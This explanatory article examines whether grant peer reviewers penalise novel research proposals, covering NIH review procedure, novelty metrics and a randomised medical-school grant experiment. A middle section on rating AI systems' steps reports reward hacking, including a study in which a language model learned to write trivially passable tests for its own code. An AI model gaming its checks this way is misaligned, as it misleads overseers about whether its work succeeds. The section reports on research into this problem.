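# Do Evaluators Penalise Novel Proposals? How to Test for It, Correct It and Weigh It When Rating an AI System's Steps

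## What reviewers are asked to do and why novelty might cost points

Expert reviewers sometimes score novel research proposals lower than proposals that are closer to existing work but similar on other measured features. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found this penalty in a grant competition at an American medical school, mainly for the most novel fifth of the proposals.

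Nobody can measure in advance what research will yield, so funders use peer review, in which specialists read and score competing proposals. According to Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, funders allocate more than 95% of academic medical research funding this way. A poor score can end a line of work. According to earlier research cited by Boudreau and colleagues, applicants abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down.

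### From scores to awards

*Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how panels of scientists score applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. At least three panel members write critiques of each application and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then generally discusses only the applications whose average score is in the better half. After the discussion, every member gives a final score, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages these scores. Staff at the institute that would fund the work consider that average, the critiques and the institute's priorities, then propose a list of awards to the institute's leaders, who decide.

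A penalty can therefore hurt a proposal early, by keeping it out of the discussion in which a supporter might have argued for it. Fewer proposals than usual currently reach that discussion. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, most panels preparing for the January 2027 funding round will discuss only 30–35% of applications, although those in the middle third can still be funded without discussion.

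How much a small difference in score matters also depends on how the funder uses the average. About half of NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff score that decided most awards. NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on paylines from January 2026 and to consider the whole review. In August 2026 it proposed withholding the final average even from its own staff. Reviewers' scores would still sort the applications, but staff would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter, in the next quarter, or among those the panel did not discuss.

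Innovation contests are often simpler. In the medical school competition the reviewers never met, and the 12 proposals with the highest average scores won.

What a reviewer's score means depends partly on the instructions. NIH asks reviewers to judge overall how likely a project is to have a sustained and powerful influence on its field. To reach that judgement under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they give one mark for the importance of the research, which includes innovation, and another for its rigour and feasibility. They also check that the team has the expertise and resources it needs. Novelty can raise the mark for importance but lower the one for feasibility. It can also lower the mark for importance, because reviewers consider the earlier literature and preliminary data behind the idea, and an unusual idea will often have less of both. NIH asks reviewers to consider whether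 the potential for a major advance makes up for doubtful feasibility, but leaves them to decide how much weight to give each.

### Judging work before anyone has done it

Journal reviewers judge a finished study, whereas grant reviewers have to forecast what a project will produce, normally in a single round that gives applicants no chance to revise, as *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* points out. Reviewers have less to go on the earlier the work is. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), a working paper on the medical school competition, compares evaluating an embryonic idea with evaluating a tenure case, where the committee can look back over years of completed work.

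One simple way to picture a reviewer's score is as the proposal's true value plus an error:

score = true value + error

The main reason to average reviewers' ratings is that errors that vary at random from one reviewer to the next tend to cancel. These errors can be large. In a 1981 study of proposals to the National Science Foundation, which the working paper cites, reviewers of the same proposal differed by more than the proposals did. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most reviewers make in the same direction, however many reviewers there are. If reviewers generally underrate novel work, a bigger panel will underrate it more consistently.

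Such an error is also difficult to catch afterwards. The true value of an idea is hard to establish even years later, and the review affects the evidence, because funded projects get money that helps them succeed while many rejected ones never take place.

### Novelty, distance and risk

Novelty is how far a proposal's combination of ideas, methods or topics departs from existing work. It is a matter of degree, since even radical proposals mostly recombine existing knowledge. Evaluator distance is how far a proposal lies from a reviewer's own expertise, so unlike novelty it varies by reviewer. In the medical school competition, Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to novel proposals but also to proposals close to their own field. Anyone who treated "unfamiliar to this reviewer" as a proxy for "novel" would have wrongly expected specialists to give higher scores.

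Risk is different again, and refers to the spread of a project's possible outcomes, including good ones. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, observe that research outcomes mostly range from zero upward, because a failed project usually leaves knowledge where it was and does no harm. They also warn against assuming that a new direction is the risky one. Their example is the immunologist James Allison, who kept working on a single way of getting the immune system to attack cancer after clinicians had grown sceptical of the whole field and drug companies had lost interest. Persisting was arguably riskier than changing direction, and it led to an approved drug in 2011 and a share of a Nobel Prize in 2018.

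Funders may also treat risk and novelty differently. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 NIH grant cycles and found that riskier grants were renewed less often, while more novel ones were renewed more often. All of those grants had already passed a first review, so we cannot infer from this how novel applications fare on their first attempt. But the result does show that evidence about risk cannot be used as evidence about novelty.

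To illustrate the difference between these terms, suppose two teams want to detect thyroid cancer earlier. The first proposes to refine a standard ultrasound checklist. The second proposes to look for signs of the disease in voice recordings, a combination of endocrinology and speech acoustics that appears in no published paper. The voice proposal is more novel regardless of who reviews it, but a speech scientist will find it close to their own field, while a kidney specialist will be some way from both proposals. The voice proposal isn't necessarily riskier. Its team may already have an archive of recordings that is bound to give a modestly useful answer, while the ultrasound team may depend on a large trial that will either change medical practice or produce nothing useful.

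Now suppose the two proposals match on the applicants' records and every other measured feature, but reviewers give the ultrasound proposal an average of 7 out of 10 and the voice proposal a 6. This one-point gap is a novelty penalty, meaning a lower score for the more novel proposal when other measured features are equal. The penalty may be accurate. If funders could run many projects of each type and value the results on the same scale, the ultrasound projects might average 7 and the voice projects 6. But if the ultrasound projects averaged 7 and the voice projects 6.7, only 0.3 of the gap would reflect a difference in expected value. The penalty would be 0.7 points too large, and this excess would be a novelty bias. Reviewers' scores are enough to detect a penalty, but showing that it is a bias requires evidence of the proposals' value that doesn't come from those scores.

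### Kuhn's conjecture and the other explanations

The idea that science resists departures from the familiar is usually traced to the historian Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) used "paradigm" for an achievement that, for a time, gives a research community its model problems and solutions. Most scientists spend nearly all their careers on what Kuhn called normal science, which works within the paradigm and assumes that the community already knows what the world is like. Kuhn wrote that normal science "often suppresses fundamental novelties" because they undermine its basic commitments. He also argued that a researcher whose project doesn't come near the expected result has usually failed as a scientist.

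Kuhn credited the commitments that suppress novelty with making normal research unusually efficient, and thought the suppression could not last very long because work within a paradigm keeps turning up anomalies that the paradigm cannot absorb. People who cite Kuhn against peer review tend to leave this out. Kuhn was also describing whole sciences over decades, whereas a funding panel meets for a day or two. The 2012 working paper by Boudreau and colleagues extends the argument to such panels. If Kuhn was right, researchers will propose less novel work in the first place, and funders may then mark down the novel work they do receive. A study of submitted proposals can detect only the second effect.

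Reviewers might give a novel proposal a lower score because they misjudge it. Experts read a familiar field well because they have learned its patterns, but they may misconstrue a novel proposal if they read it through those same patterns. Boudreau and colleagues point to psychological research in which expert judgement deteriorated sharply outside the area where people had acquired it, sometimes so much that a crude statistical formula did better. Reviewers might also have ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds they cannot estimate, which would lower their scores even if they understood the proposal well. They might also have private reasons to protect an approach on which they have built a career.

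The remaining explanation is that the reviewers are right. Established approaches have survived much testing, and departures from them may achieve less on average. The working paper cites patent research which found that unusual combinations of technologies were less successful on average, but their success varied more and they produced more of the breakthroughs. A low score for such a project could be a sound estimate of its average result and still be a poor guide for a funder who wants breakthroughs.

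For decades there was little evidence for choosing among these accounts. Boudreau and colleagues reviewed the literature on grant review since the 1970s and found mostly testimonials and surveys, along with several field studies. A 2010 article, *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, noted that the evidence on journal review was much firmer than the evidence on grant review. In 2014 *The Transformative Nature of Transparency in Research Funding* was still quoting a 2007 review that called experiments on grant review an urgent need. Confidentiality explains some of the delay. Outside researchers typically cannot see unfunded applications, and Azoulay and Greenblatt report that NIH destroys individual scores to protect its reviewers. Even with full observational records, low scores for novel proposals could be due to their novelty, the applicants' inexperience or the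 choice of reviewers. Researchers did not begin running grant competitions with randomly assigned reviewers until the 2010s.

### Rating the steps of an AI system

A similar problem may arise in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, so what the system learns depends on what the reward measures. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets high rewards for behaviour its designers would not want.

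Take a system that has to write a program. It might read the request, draft some tests, write the code and then revise it. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for instance on whether the finished program works. A step rating is a score for one intermediate step, such as the draft of the tests, and it comes from a person or from another AI model. The developer also has to decide how far ahead the training looks. Ordinarily, it favours a step according to the reward for that step plus the rewards that follow:

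r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Counting later rewards can teach a system to plan, but it can also teach it to take a step now that makes a later evaluation easier to fool.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced a small case of this in *MONA*. They had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code, which they scored partly against the model's own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Their alternative, also called MONA, sets γ to zero, so that each step counts only for its own reward. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the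 step will be for the rest of the task, to keep the system from becoming short-sighted. A model trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

Such training is attractive because it gives a system no incentive to use one step to prepare to mislead the rater at a later one. Rating each step is not enough to achieve this, since the ordinary training in these experiments also rewarded each step. The training must also ignore later rewards, and the overseer must not base approval on how things actually turned out. Even then, the system can gain by making the present step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose dangers they considered limited.

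They also say performance may suffer, because a system that learns only from what its overseer expects to work will not learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot follow. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human rating it on the spot would probably have marked it down, whereas an outcome reward would have credited it with the win.

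Rating a step on its promise is much like reviewing a grant proposal, since both involve guessing where unfinished work will lead. But steps are smaller than proposals, the rater may be a model with its own tendencies, and a rating affects what the system tries in future as well as what happens to the current step. The grant studies give reason to ask whether raters who mark down unfamiliar proposals would also mark down unfamiliar steps that are just as likely to lead to success, but they do not show whether this happens.

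## Measuring how novel a proposal is

To test whether reviewers penalise novelty, a funder needs a measure of each proposal's novelty that does not come from the reviewers' scores. Researchers have derived such measures from subject keywords, reference lists, the text itself, people's ratings and, most recently, literature searches by language models. All compare the proposal with a collection of earlier work. Zhao and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* that almost every measure gives only local novelty, meaning novelty relative to the collection used, because no collection covers every field and period.

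### Unseen pairs of keywords

In the medical school competition, Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of all possible pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. The keywords came from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the fixed vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index biomedical papers, which had 26,579 terms in its 2012 edition. They hired a librarian trained in the library's rules to index the proposals in the same way, and the average proposal received about 12 terms.

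A proposal with N terms has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the librarian gives the proposal to detect thyroid cancer from voice recordings 12 terms, including "Thyroid Neoplasms" and "Speech Acoustics", which make 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs. If 6 of those pairs have never appeared together, the share of unseen pairs is 6/66, or 9.1%. The last step turns this share into a percentile. If 120 of the 150 proposals have a lower share, the voice proposal is at about the 80th percentile. Percentiles are easy to read but hide the size of the differences. If most proposals have shares close to zero, one more unseen pair could move a proposal up many places.

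The measure works on short proposals and needs no judgement from reviewers. But an unseen pair isn't always a sign of originality. It can also come from a proposal that combines unrelated aims, or from a librarian choosing an obscure term where most indexers would have used a common one. In a proposal with 12 terms, each term belongs to 11 pairs, so one odd choice could make 16.7% of the pairs unseen, nearly twice the voice proposal's share.

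The measure also misses new ideas about familiar subjects. A hypothesis that reverses the accepted direction of causation between obesity and some hormone may score zero, because its terms have appeared together many times. A pair of terms that appeared together once, decades ago, also counts as no more novel than one that appears every week.

Another problem is that the library applies new vocabulary terms to older papers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, give the example of "Heme-Binding Proteins", a term introduced in 2020 that now appears on a paper from 2012. The same proposal could therefore get a different score depending on when someone downloaded the data.

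Boudreau and colleagues describe their method in two ways, which matters to anyone copying it. In the text, they say they counted new pairs of terms, but their list of variables defines the measure as the share of new terms. These measures are very different, since a proposal can combine well-established terms in ways nobody has tried.

### Unusual combinations in the reference list

Reference lists also show what a piece of work combines. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, paired up all the journals that a paper cites and looked for pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They then added up the new pairs, giving more weight to journals that have little in common:

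novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs

Similarity here runs from 0 to 1 and is high when papers tend to cite the two journals alongside the same other journals. One example is a 2004 paper on a method for imaging brain tissue. It cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, 9 of them new. Its score of 5.79 put it in the top 1% of its field. All 9 new pairs include *Nature Materials*, so the paper would have scored zero if it had not cited that journal.

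Of the papers published in 2001, 89% contained no new pair and so scored zero. This measure can therefore pick out a few very unusual papers but can't rank the rest. To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues ignored the less-cited half of journals and counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. A funder can't apply the reuse rule to a proposal that has just arrived. The rule also removes new combinations that nobody took up, which is a problem for anyone measuring how often novel work fails.

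Uzzi and colleagues introduced a more gradual measure in 2013, which Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, recalculated for almost 38 million papers. They counted how often papers in a given year cited each pair of journals together. They then shuffled the citations ten times to see how often the pair would occur by chance, and compared the two:

z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of shuffled counts

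If papers cite two journals together 20 times, but the shuffled counts average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, then z is −3 and the pair is atypical. A paper's novelty score is the 10th percentile of z across its pairs, so it reflects the more unusual ones. The median z measures how conventional the paper is. A paper can be both novel and conventional, for instance if it adds one method from another field to an otherwise standard study.

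Zhao and Zhang cite a 2020 test in which this measure overlapped with interdisciplinarity. A study using the measure might therefore report a penalty on novelty when reviewers were penalising work that crossed fields. References may also be a poor record of where ideas come from. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, mention interviews in which researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics traced their ideas more to practical problems and conversations than to the papers they cited.

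The main difficulty with short proposals is that they have few references. Those in the medical school competition had 5.6 on average. Five references give at most 10 pairs of journals, so the 10th percentile would depend almost entirely on the most unusual pair. These measures are better suited to full applications with long bibliographies.

### Distance between texts

A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A proposal's novelty can then be measured as the distance between its embedding and those of earlier texts. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, applied this method to the abstracts of about 1,600 proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to NIH from two large American universities, including rejected proposals. They calculated each abstract's average distance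 from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, and converted it to a percentile within each year. They found that proposals with more signs of AI writing were closer to recently funded work.

Embeddings may pick up style as well as content. To check this, Qian and colleagues had a language model reword abstracts from 2021 without changing the science, and the average distance barely moved. This is reassuring for comparisons between large groups but less so for individual proposals, since some distances could have risen and others fallen without changing the average.

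The choice of comparison texts matters at least as much. Qian and colleagues compared proposals only with funded work, as did *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), which covers education research. On this measure, a kind of project that is common in journals but rarely funded by the agency would look novel. Measuring how far a proposal departs from all existing work requires comparing it with published papers too.

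Averaging over all earlier texts can also make a near-copy score as more novel than an ordinary proposal. Suppose a new proposal is nearly a copy of one of 100 earlier proposals (similarity 0.98) but has little in common with the other 99 (similarity 0.2). Its average similarity is 0.21, so its novelty is 0.79. An ordinary proposal with a similarity of 0.5 to all 100 has a novelty of only 0.5. The near-copy scores higher because its topic is rare. Using the distance to the closest earlier text would correct this, giving 0.02 for the near-copy and 0.5 for the ordinary proposal.

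*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) uses a compromise, comparing each paper with the 10 nearest papers from the previous two years. In the example above, that would still give the near-copy a novelty of 0.72. The study also standardises the scores within each year, because the nearest papers tend to get closer as the number of papers grows. This allows fair comparisons within a year, but the scores can no longer show whether research is becoming more or less novel overall.

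### Ratings by people

People can recognise a new idea expressed in familiar terms, which keyword counts miss. But how unfamiliar a proposal seems to them also depends on their expertise.

A rating that mixes novelty with evaluator distance can distort a study of reviewers' scores. The two had opposite effects in the medical school competition, so they could partly cancel out. It is also a problem if the same person rates both novelty and merit, because a reviewer who likes a proposal may be generous on both.

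It is better to use separate raters who know the field and haven't seen the scores. They should say how well they know the topic and name the closest earlier work they can think of, so that others can check their answer. It also helps to ask about particular kinds of novelty. Zhao and Zhang describe a 2021 survey in which scientists rated papers separately on the novelty of their theory, phenomenon, method and material. Except for method, the ratings agreed with a measure of how much a paper's references differed in content.

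### Literature searches by language models

A language model can also look for earlier work that contradicts a claim to be new. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that does this for papers in four phases:

1. A language model picks out the paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions, and writes 6 to 12 search queries.
2. A search engine finds earlier papers, which the system narrows down to between 60 and 80. In one example it started with 2,328 results and kept 73.
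3. The model groups the related work by topic, then checks each claimed contribution against the full text of the most relevant papers. It decides that an earlier paper can refute the claim, that it cannot, or that the relationship is unclear.
4. The system assembles the results into a report, without using the model again.

To conclude that an earlier paper can refute a claim, the model must quote matching passages from both papers. Software then searches the papers for the quotations and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it can't find them.

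A reader can check such a verdict, whereas an embedding distance comes with no explanation. But the errors tend to make proposals look more novel than they are, because a claim of novelty stands if the search misses the relevant paper or the quotation check fails. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, describes the same imbalance, in which finding nothing similar counts as support for a claim of novelty, while rejecting the claim requires a specific earlier paper. Zhang and colleagues warn that "cannot refute" does not establish novelty. Their system also ignores figures and handles equations poorly, and they acknowledge that authors could avoid detection by writing vaguely.

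Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, but had not yet measured how well it agreed with human reviewers. Outsiders could not easily check it either, because the published code relied on a private service, according to *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026). *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested a different tool, which checks ideas claim by claim. It wrongly rejected only 1.3% to 1.5% of ideas that researchers later carried out. When weaker models made the final judgement, however, it caught fewer ideas that had already been done.

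Agreement with reviewers is not always the right test. Afzal et al. (2026) evaluated a similar system against reviewers' own assessments of novelty for 182 conference submissions, which makes sense for a tool meant to assist reviewers. But in a study of whether reviewers misjudge novel work, a tool that reproduces their judgements could also reproduce their mistakes. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) instead plants earlier work and tests whether OpenNovelty finds it. A funder could run a similar test with a few proposals that it knows repeat published research.

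Even an accurate check of this kind gives a coarse score. With at most three claims per proposal, the share of claims that survive can take only a few values, so many proposals will tie. The check is more useful as a second test of proposals that another measure has ranked as highly novel.

### How the choice can change the answer

Bornmann and colleagues compared three measures on about 23,000 biomedical papers from F1000Prime, a service where experts recommend papers and tag them with labels such as "new finding". If a measure works, papers with higher scores should get more of the tags for novelty. The table shows the percentage change in the number of tags when each measure rises by one standard deviation.

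| Tag | Atypical journal pairs | First-time journal pairs | New keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | +17.7 | +1.6 | −1.3 |
| New finding | +7.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 |
| Novel drug target | +58.8 | −4.1 | −12.2 |
| Technical advance | +28.8 | −0.1 | −7.8 |

The first measure is a revised version of the one by Uzzi and colleagues, and the second is by Wang and colleagues. The third is the share of a paper's keywords that are new to its field. It does not use pairs of keywords, so its poor results are not evidence against measures that do.

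On this evidence the atypical-pairs measure is clearly the best, but it did less well in a later study. Zhao and colleagues applied the original version to papers from one journal, *PLoS ONE*, and it gave papers tagged "new finding" slightly lower novelty scores than similar papers without a tag. They proposed a measure that combines three kinds of distance between MeSH terms: how they occur together in papers, how similar their meanings are, and where they are in the MeSH hierarchy. Each distance alone matched few of the tags. The combination did better, but the differences were small. Papers with at least one novelty tag scored 0.138 on average and the comparison papers 0.135, and this difference was not statistically significant.

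The tags are also an imperfect standard. Experts gave "new finding" to 70% of the papers in the larger study, so they can hardly have reserved it for unusual work. When a tag and a measure disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong. The measures also rank papers in different orders. If they disagree about which proposals make up the most novel fifth, a study could find a penalty with one measure and none with another.

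### Choosing and checking a measure

For short biomedical proposals, keyword pairs and the distance to the closest earlier texts make a reasonable combination, because neither needs a reference list and they tend to fail in different ways. Whichever measures a funder picks, it should take these steps:

1. Choose the measure before seeing any scores. Write down which earlier work it will include, up to what date, and which edition of any vocabulary it will use. Otherwise it is too easy to try several versions and keep the one that shows a penalty.
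2. Compute a second measure from different information, and report the results for both. If only one shows a penalty, find out which proposals the two rank differently.
3. Read the most novel fifth by hand. With 150 proposals, that means 30. Two people who haven't seen the scores should decide whether each one is original, incoherent or the result of a coding accident. They should also read some of the others, to find original proposals that the measure missed.
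4. Test for a curve as well as a straight line. Suppose the average scores, from the least to the most novel fifth, are 5.0, 5.6, 6.0, 5.8 and 5.0. A straight line through these is almost flat, although the most novel fifth scores a full point less than the middle one. Boudreau and colleagues looked for such patterns by adding a squared term, score = a + b × novelty + c × novelty², and by comparing the fifths directly. The squared term uses all the data but assumes a smooth curve, while the fifths show where scores drop but leave fewer proposals in each group.

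## Running a randomised test: the medical grant experiment

Staff usually pick reviewers to suit each proposal, so a funder that compares the scores of novel and conventional proposals will struggle to interpret the result. If unusual proposals tend to go to stricter reviewers, they will score lower even if no reviewer penalises novelty. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. Their competition is a good model for such a test, although random assignment reveals less about the effect of novelty than it seems to.

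### How the competition worked

According to *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013), the competition began in February 2010, when the president of Harvard emailed more than 40,000 staff and students, inviting them to suggest research questions about type 1 diabetes. The organisers also advertised in *Nature* and on InnoCentive, a website for prize contests. After six weeks they had 195 entries from 163 people. Removing duplicates and incomplete entries left 150.

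Entrants had to propose a question or hypothesis, but they didn't need the means to pursue it. Only 9% of them said they knew the disease intimately, and about 42% were new to the field. The 12 winners included a retired dentist, a college senior and several biomedical researchers. Each received $2,500, and their ideas shaped a later call for proposals with $1 million in research grants.

Boudreau and colleagues wanted proposals that varied in novelty, so the call named a disease but no existing line of research. Entries averaged about 1,400 words and did not need preliminary data. According to their 2012 working paper, the organisers also encouraged "out of the box" ideas. Reviewers who saw those messages had a reason to be generous towards new ideas.

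To get reviewers with varied expertise, the researchers invited 180 of the medical school's most published faculty. A third had published on the disease, a third had not but had co-authored with someone who had, and a third had done neither. Half of each group were senior. The 142 who took part had an average of 101 publications.

The researchers divided the proposals at random into ten blocks of 15 and assigned each reviewer at random to one block. Each proposal therefore had about 14 reviewers, and all 142 reviewers together gave 142 × 15 = 2,130 scores. The blocks made the paperwork easier but prevented reviewers from comparing proposals from different blocks.

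The review was triple-blind. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who the other reviewers were, and authors did not know who reviewed their proposals. A reviewer might still have recognised a colleague's idea, so the researchers looked at 39 cases in which reviewer and author worked at the same hospital or organisation and 11 in which they had written a paper together. Neither connection made a detectable difference, though 11 cases are too few to detect anything but a very large one.

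Reviewers scored each proposal's impact on care, patients or research from 1 to 10. Boudreau and colleagues give a fuller wording of the question in their working paper. It asked about the impact of research that *successfully* followed the proposal. Reviewers were therefore supposed to ignore the chance of failure when scoring impact, and they rated feasibility separately.

The scores averaged 5.7 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation, and differences between reviewers explained 19%. Guinan and colleagues calculated what would have happened if three randomly chosen reviewers had decided the awards and the top 10% of proposals had won. The proposal that the full set of reviewers ranked first would have won 81% of the time, and the one they ranked fifth would have won 56% of the time.

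### Closer experts gave lower scores

Random assignment gives its clearest evidence about evaluator distance, because it varies from one reviewer to the next. Boudreau and colleagues compared each proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications and converted the result to a percentile. They then used this equation:

scoreᵢⱼ = β × distanceᵢⱼ + δᵢ + ηⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here i is the reviewer and j is the proposal. δᵢ is how generous reviewer i is in general. ηⱼ covers everything about proposal j that affects all its reviewers alike, including its quality, and εᵢⱼ is leftover noise. β is the remaining difference in score between the closest and the most distant reviewers.

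Without the term for reviewers' generosity, β was 1.10 points (standard error 0.19), and reviewers who had never published on the disease gave another 0.36 points. With both terms, β was 0.86 (0.33). Scores rose steadily with distance, so the closest experts were the harshest. When the researchers let β vary between reviewers, it averaged 1.48 with a standard deviation of 0.61. If it follows a bell curve, more than 99% of reviewers were harsher on work closer to their own.

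### The estimate for novelty

Novelty is harder to study because it does not vary by reviewer, so ηⱼ would absorb it along with everything else about the proposal. The researchers therefore replaced ηⱼ with novelty and a list of other measured features, X:

scoreᵢⱼ = β × distanceᵢⱼ + γ × noveltyⱼ + ζ × Xⱼ + δᵢ + εᵢⱼ

X included the author's publications and citations, the numbers of words, references, figures and keywords in the proposal, and whether it had an introduction. It also included indicators for many individual keywords, to account for topic. The researchers had these data only for entrants from the university, which reduced the sample from 2,130 scores to 689.

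Novelty was also a percentile, so γ is the difference in score between the least and the most novel proposals when the features in X are equal. It was −2.67 points (standard error 0.64) without distance in the equation and −2.80 (0.64) with it. When the researchers added more measures of the author's record but left out distance, it was −3.10 (0.89).

When Boudreau and colleagues estimated the novelty and distance effects together in the smaller sample, the distance effect was 1.48 points, about half the size of the novelty effect, though they describe the two as comparable in size.

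### From a uniform penalty to a curve

The 2012 working paper used the same scores but reached a different conclusion about the shape of the penalty. In it, Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that were unseen, without converting it to a percentile. The share ranged from 0 to 0.47, with an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Across all 2,130 scores, holding constant the reviewer and the number of keywords, the score fell by 2.21 points per unit of novelty, or 2.21 × 0.11 = 0.24 points per standard deviation. When they lowered each proposal's average score by 0.24 and ranked it again, it dropped an average of 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points.

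The researchers first described the novelty penalty as uniform, meaning that each increase in novelty lowered scores by about the same amount. In the published version, they instead reported that scores rose with novelty at the low end and that the penalty came largely from the most novel fifth of proposals. Both the squared novelty term and the comparison of fifths showed this curve.

The curve was already present in one of the working paper's robustness checks:

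change in score = 3.63 × novelty − 14.9 × novelty²

The researchers described the curve as slightly concave, but it rises before it falls. It peaks where the share of unseen pairs is 3.63/(2 × 14.9) = 0.12, a little below the average novelty. A proposal there would score about 0.2 points higher than one with barely any unseen pairs. That advantage disappears at a share of about 0.24, and a proposal at the maximum of 0.47 would score about 1.6 points lower than one with barely any. This check used all 150 proposals, so the curve does not depend on the smaller in-house sample.

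Reviewers therefore marked proposals down for greater novelty only in the upper part of the range. Among the more conventional proposals, they preferred some novelty to almost none. The −2.67 figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to a hump-shaped relationship, so it may be far from the actual gap in scores between the least and the most novel proposals. A funder that added points in proportion to novelty would raise the scores of many proposals that reviewers had not penalised.

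The turning point may also differ in an ordinary grant programme. Guinan and colleagues compared the entries with random sets of 150 published papers on type 1 diabetes. On average, the entries shared 208 keywords with a set of papers, while two sets of papers shared 306 with each other. The entries as a group therefore differed somewhat from the existing literature, so a proposal that counted as conventional in this contest might look fairly unusual in another.

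### Self-interest, noise or misreading

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for their findings: self-interest, noisier impressions of unfamiliar work, and bounded rationality (the limits on what even honest experts can notice and interpret).

A self-interested reviewer might mark down rivals or favour allies. Either bias should be strongest for proposals very close to the reviewer's own work, especially if they are novel enough to threaten it. The researchers found no such pattern. Scores did not jump or drop for the closest proposals, and the effect of distance did not vary detectably with the reviewer's seniority, years since graduation or gender, or with the proposal's novelty. But the estimate for novelty was imprecise, at −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 1.7, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as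 that of distance itself.

The working paper contains a result that fits self-interest better than the researchers allowed. Boudreau and colleagues found that the novelty penalty varied with the reviewer's number of publications. For each extra publication, the novelty coefficient changed by:

−0.057 + 0.067 × distance

The formula implies that well-published reviewers were somewhat harsher on novel work close to their own field, as self-interest would predict. The researchers concluded the opposite, but distance in that version is larger for more distant work. The change is about zero at the average distance of 0.87 and negative for closer proposals. The effect is small and came from one of several combinations the researchers tried, so it may be due to chance.

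If reviewers merely had noisier impressions of unfamiliar work, their scores should have been more scattered but no lower on average. To test this, Boudreau and colleagues let the size of the error in their equation vary:

error multiplier = 1 + a × distance + b × novelty

They estimated a at −0.21 (standard error 0.17) and b at −0.19 (0.16). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and both are negative, which would mean slightly less scatter. In the working paper, they also found that reviewers of the same proposal disagreed no more when it was novel. If only a minority of reviewers had disliked novelty, their low scores should have widened the spread, so the result suggests that most reviewers shared the same error or judgement.

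The spread of scores doesn't show whether novel projects were riskier than others. Fourteen reviewers could all give a 5 to a project that will either fail completely or transform treatment. But if the novel proposals included more future successes and more failures, and reviewers could tell which was which, the scores of novel proposals should have differed more from one another than those of other proposals. They didn't, so either reviewers could not pick out the promising ones, or the novel proposals in this contest varied no more in value than the rest.

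The most distant reviewers, who knew least, gave the highest scores. If uncertainty had put reviewers off directly, this group should have given the lowest. Boudreau and colleagues accept that ambiguity aversion could still explain the novelty penalty if reviewers dislike untested ideas but don't mind their own ignorance of a field.

They favour bounded rationality because it can account for both main findings. Close experts notice more about a proposal, and much of what they notice may be flaws, while any expert may misread a very novel proposal. However, this explanation fits partly because it is flexible. If closer experts had given higher scores, one could have argued that they noticed more merits.

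For further support, the researchers ranked the proposals using only the score from each one's closest reviewer. On average, a proposal's place in this ranking differed by 31.8 from its place in the ranking by all reviewers. Matthews, in *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’*, reported this as a drop of about 30 places for proposals in the reviewer's own field, but the figure counts rises as well as falls. A large difference is unsurprising, because a single score is much noisier than an average of 14, and two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average.

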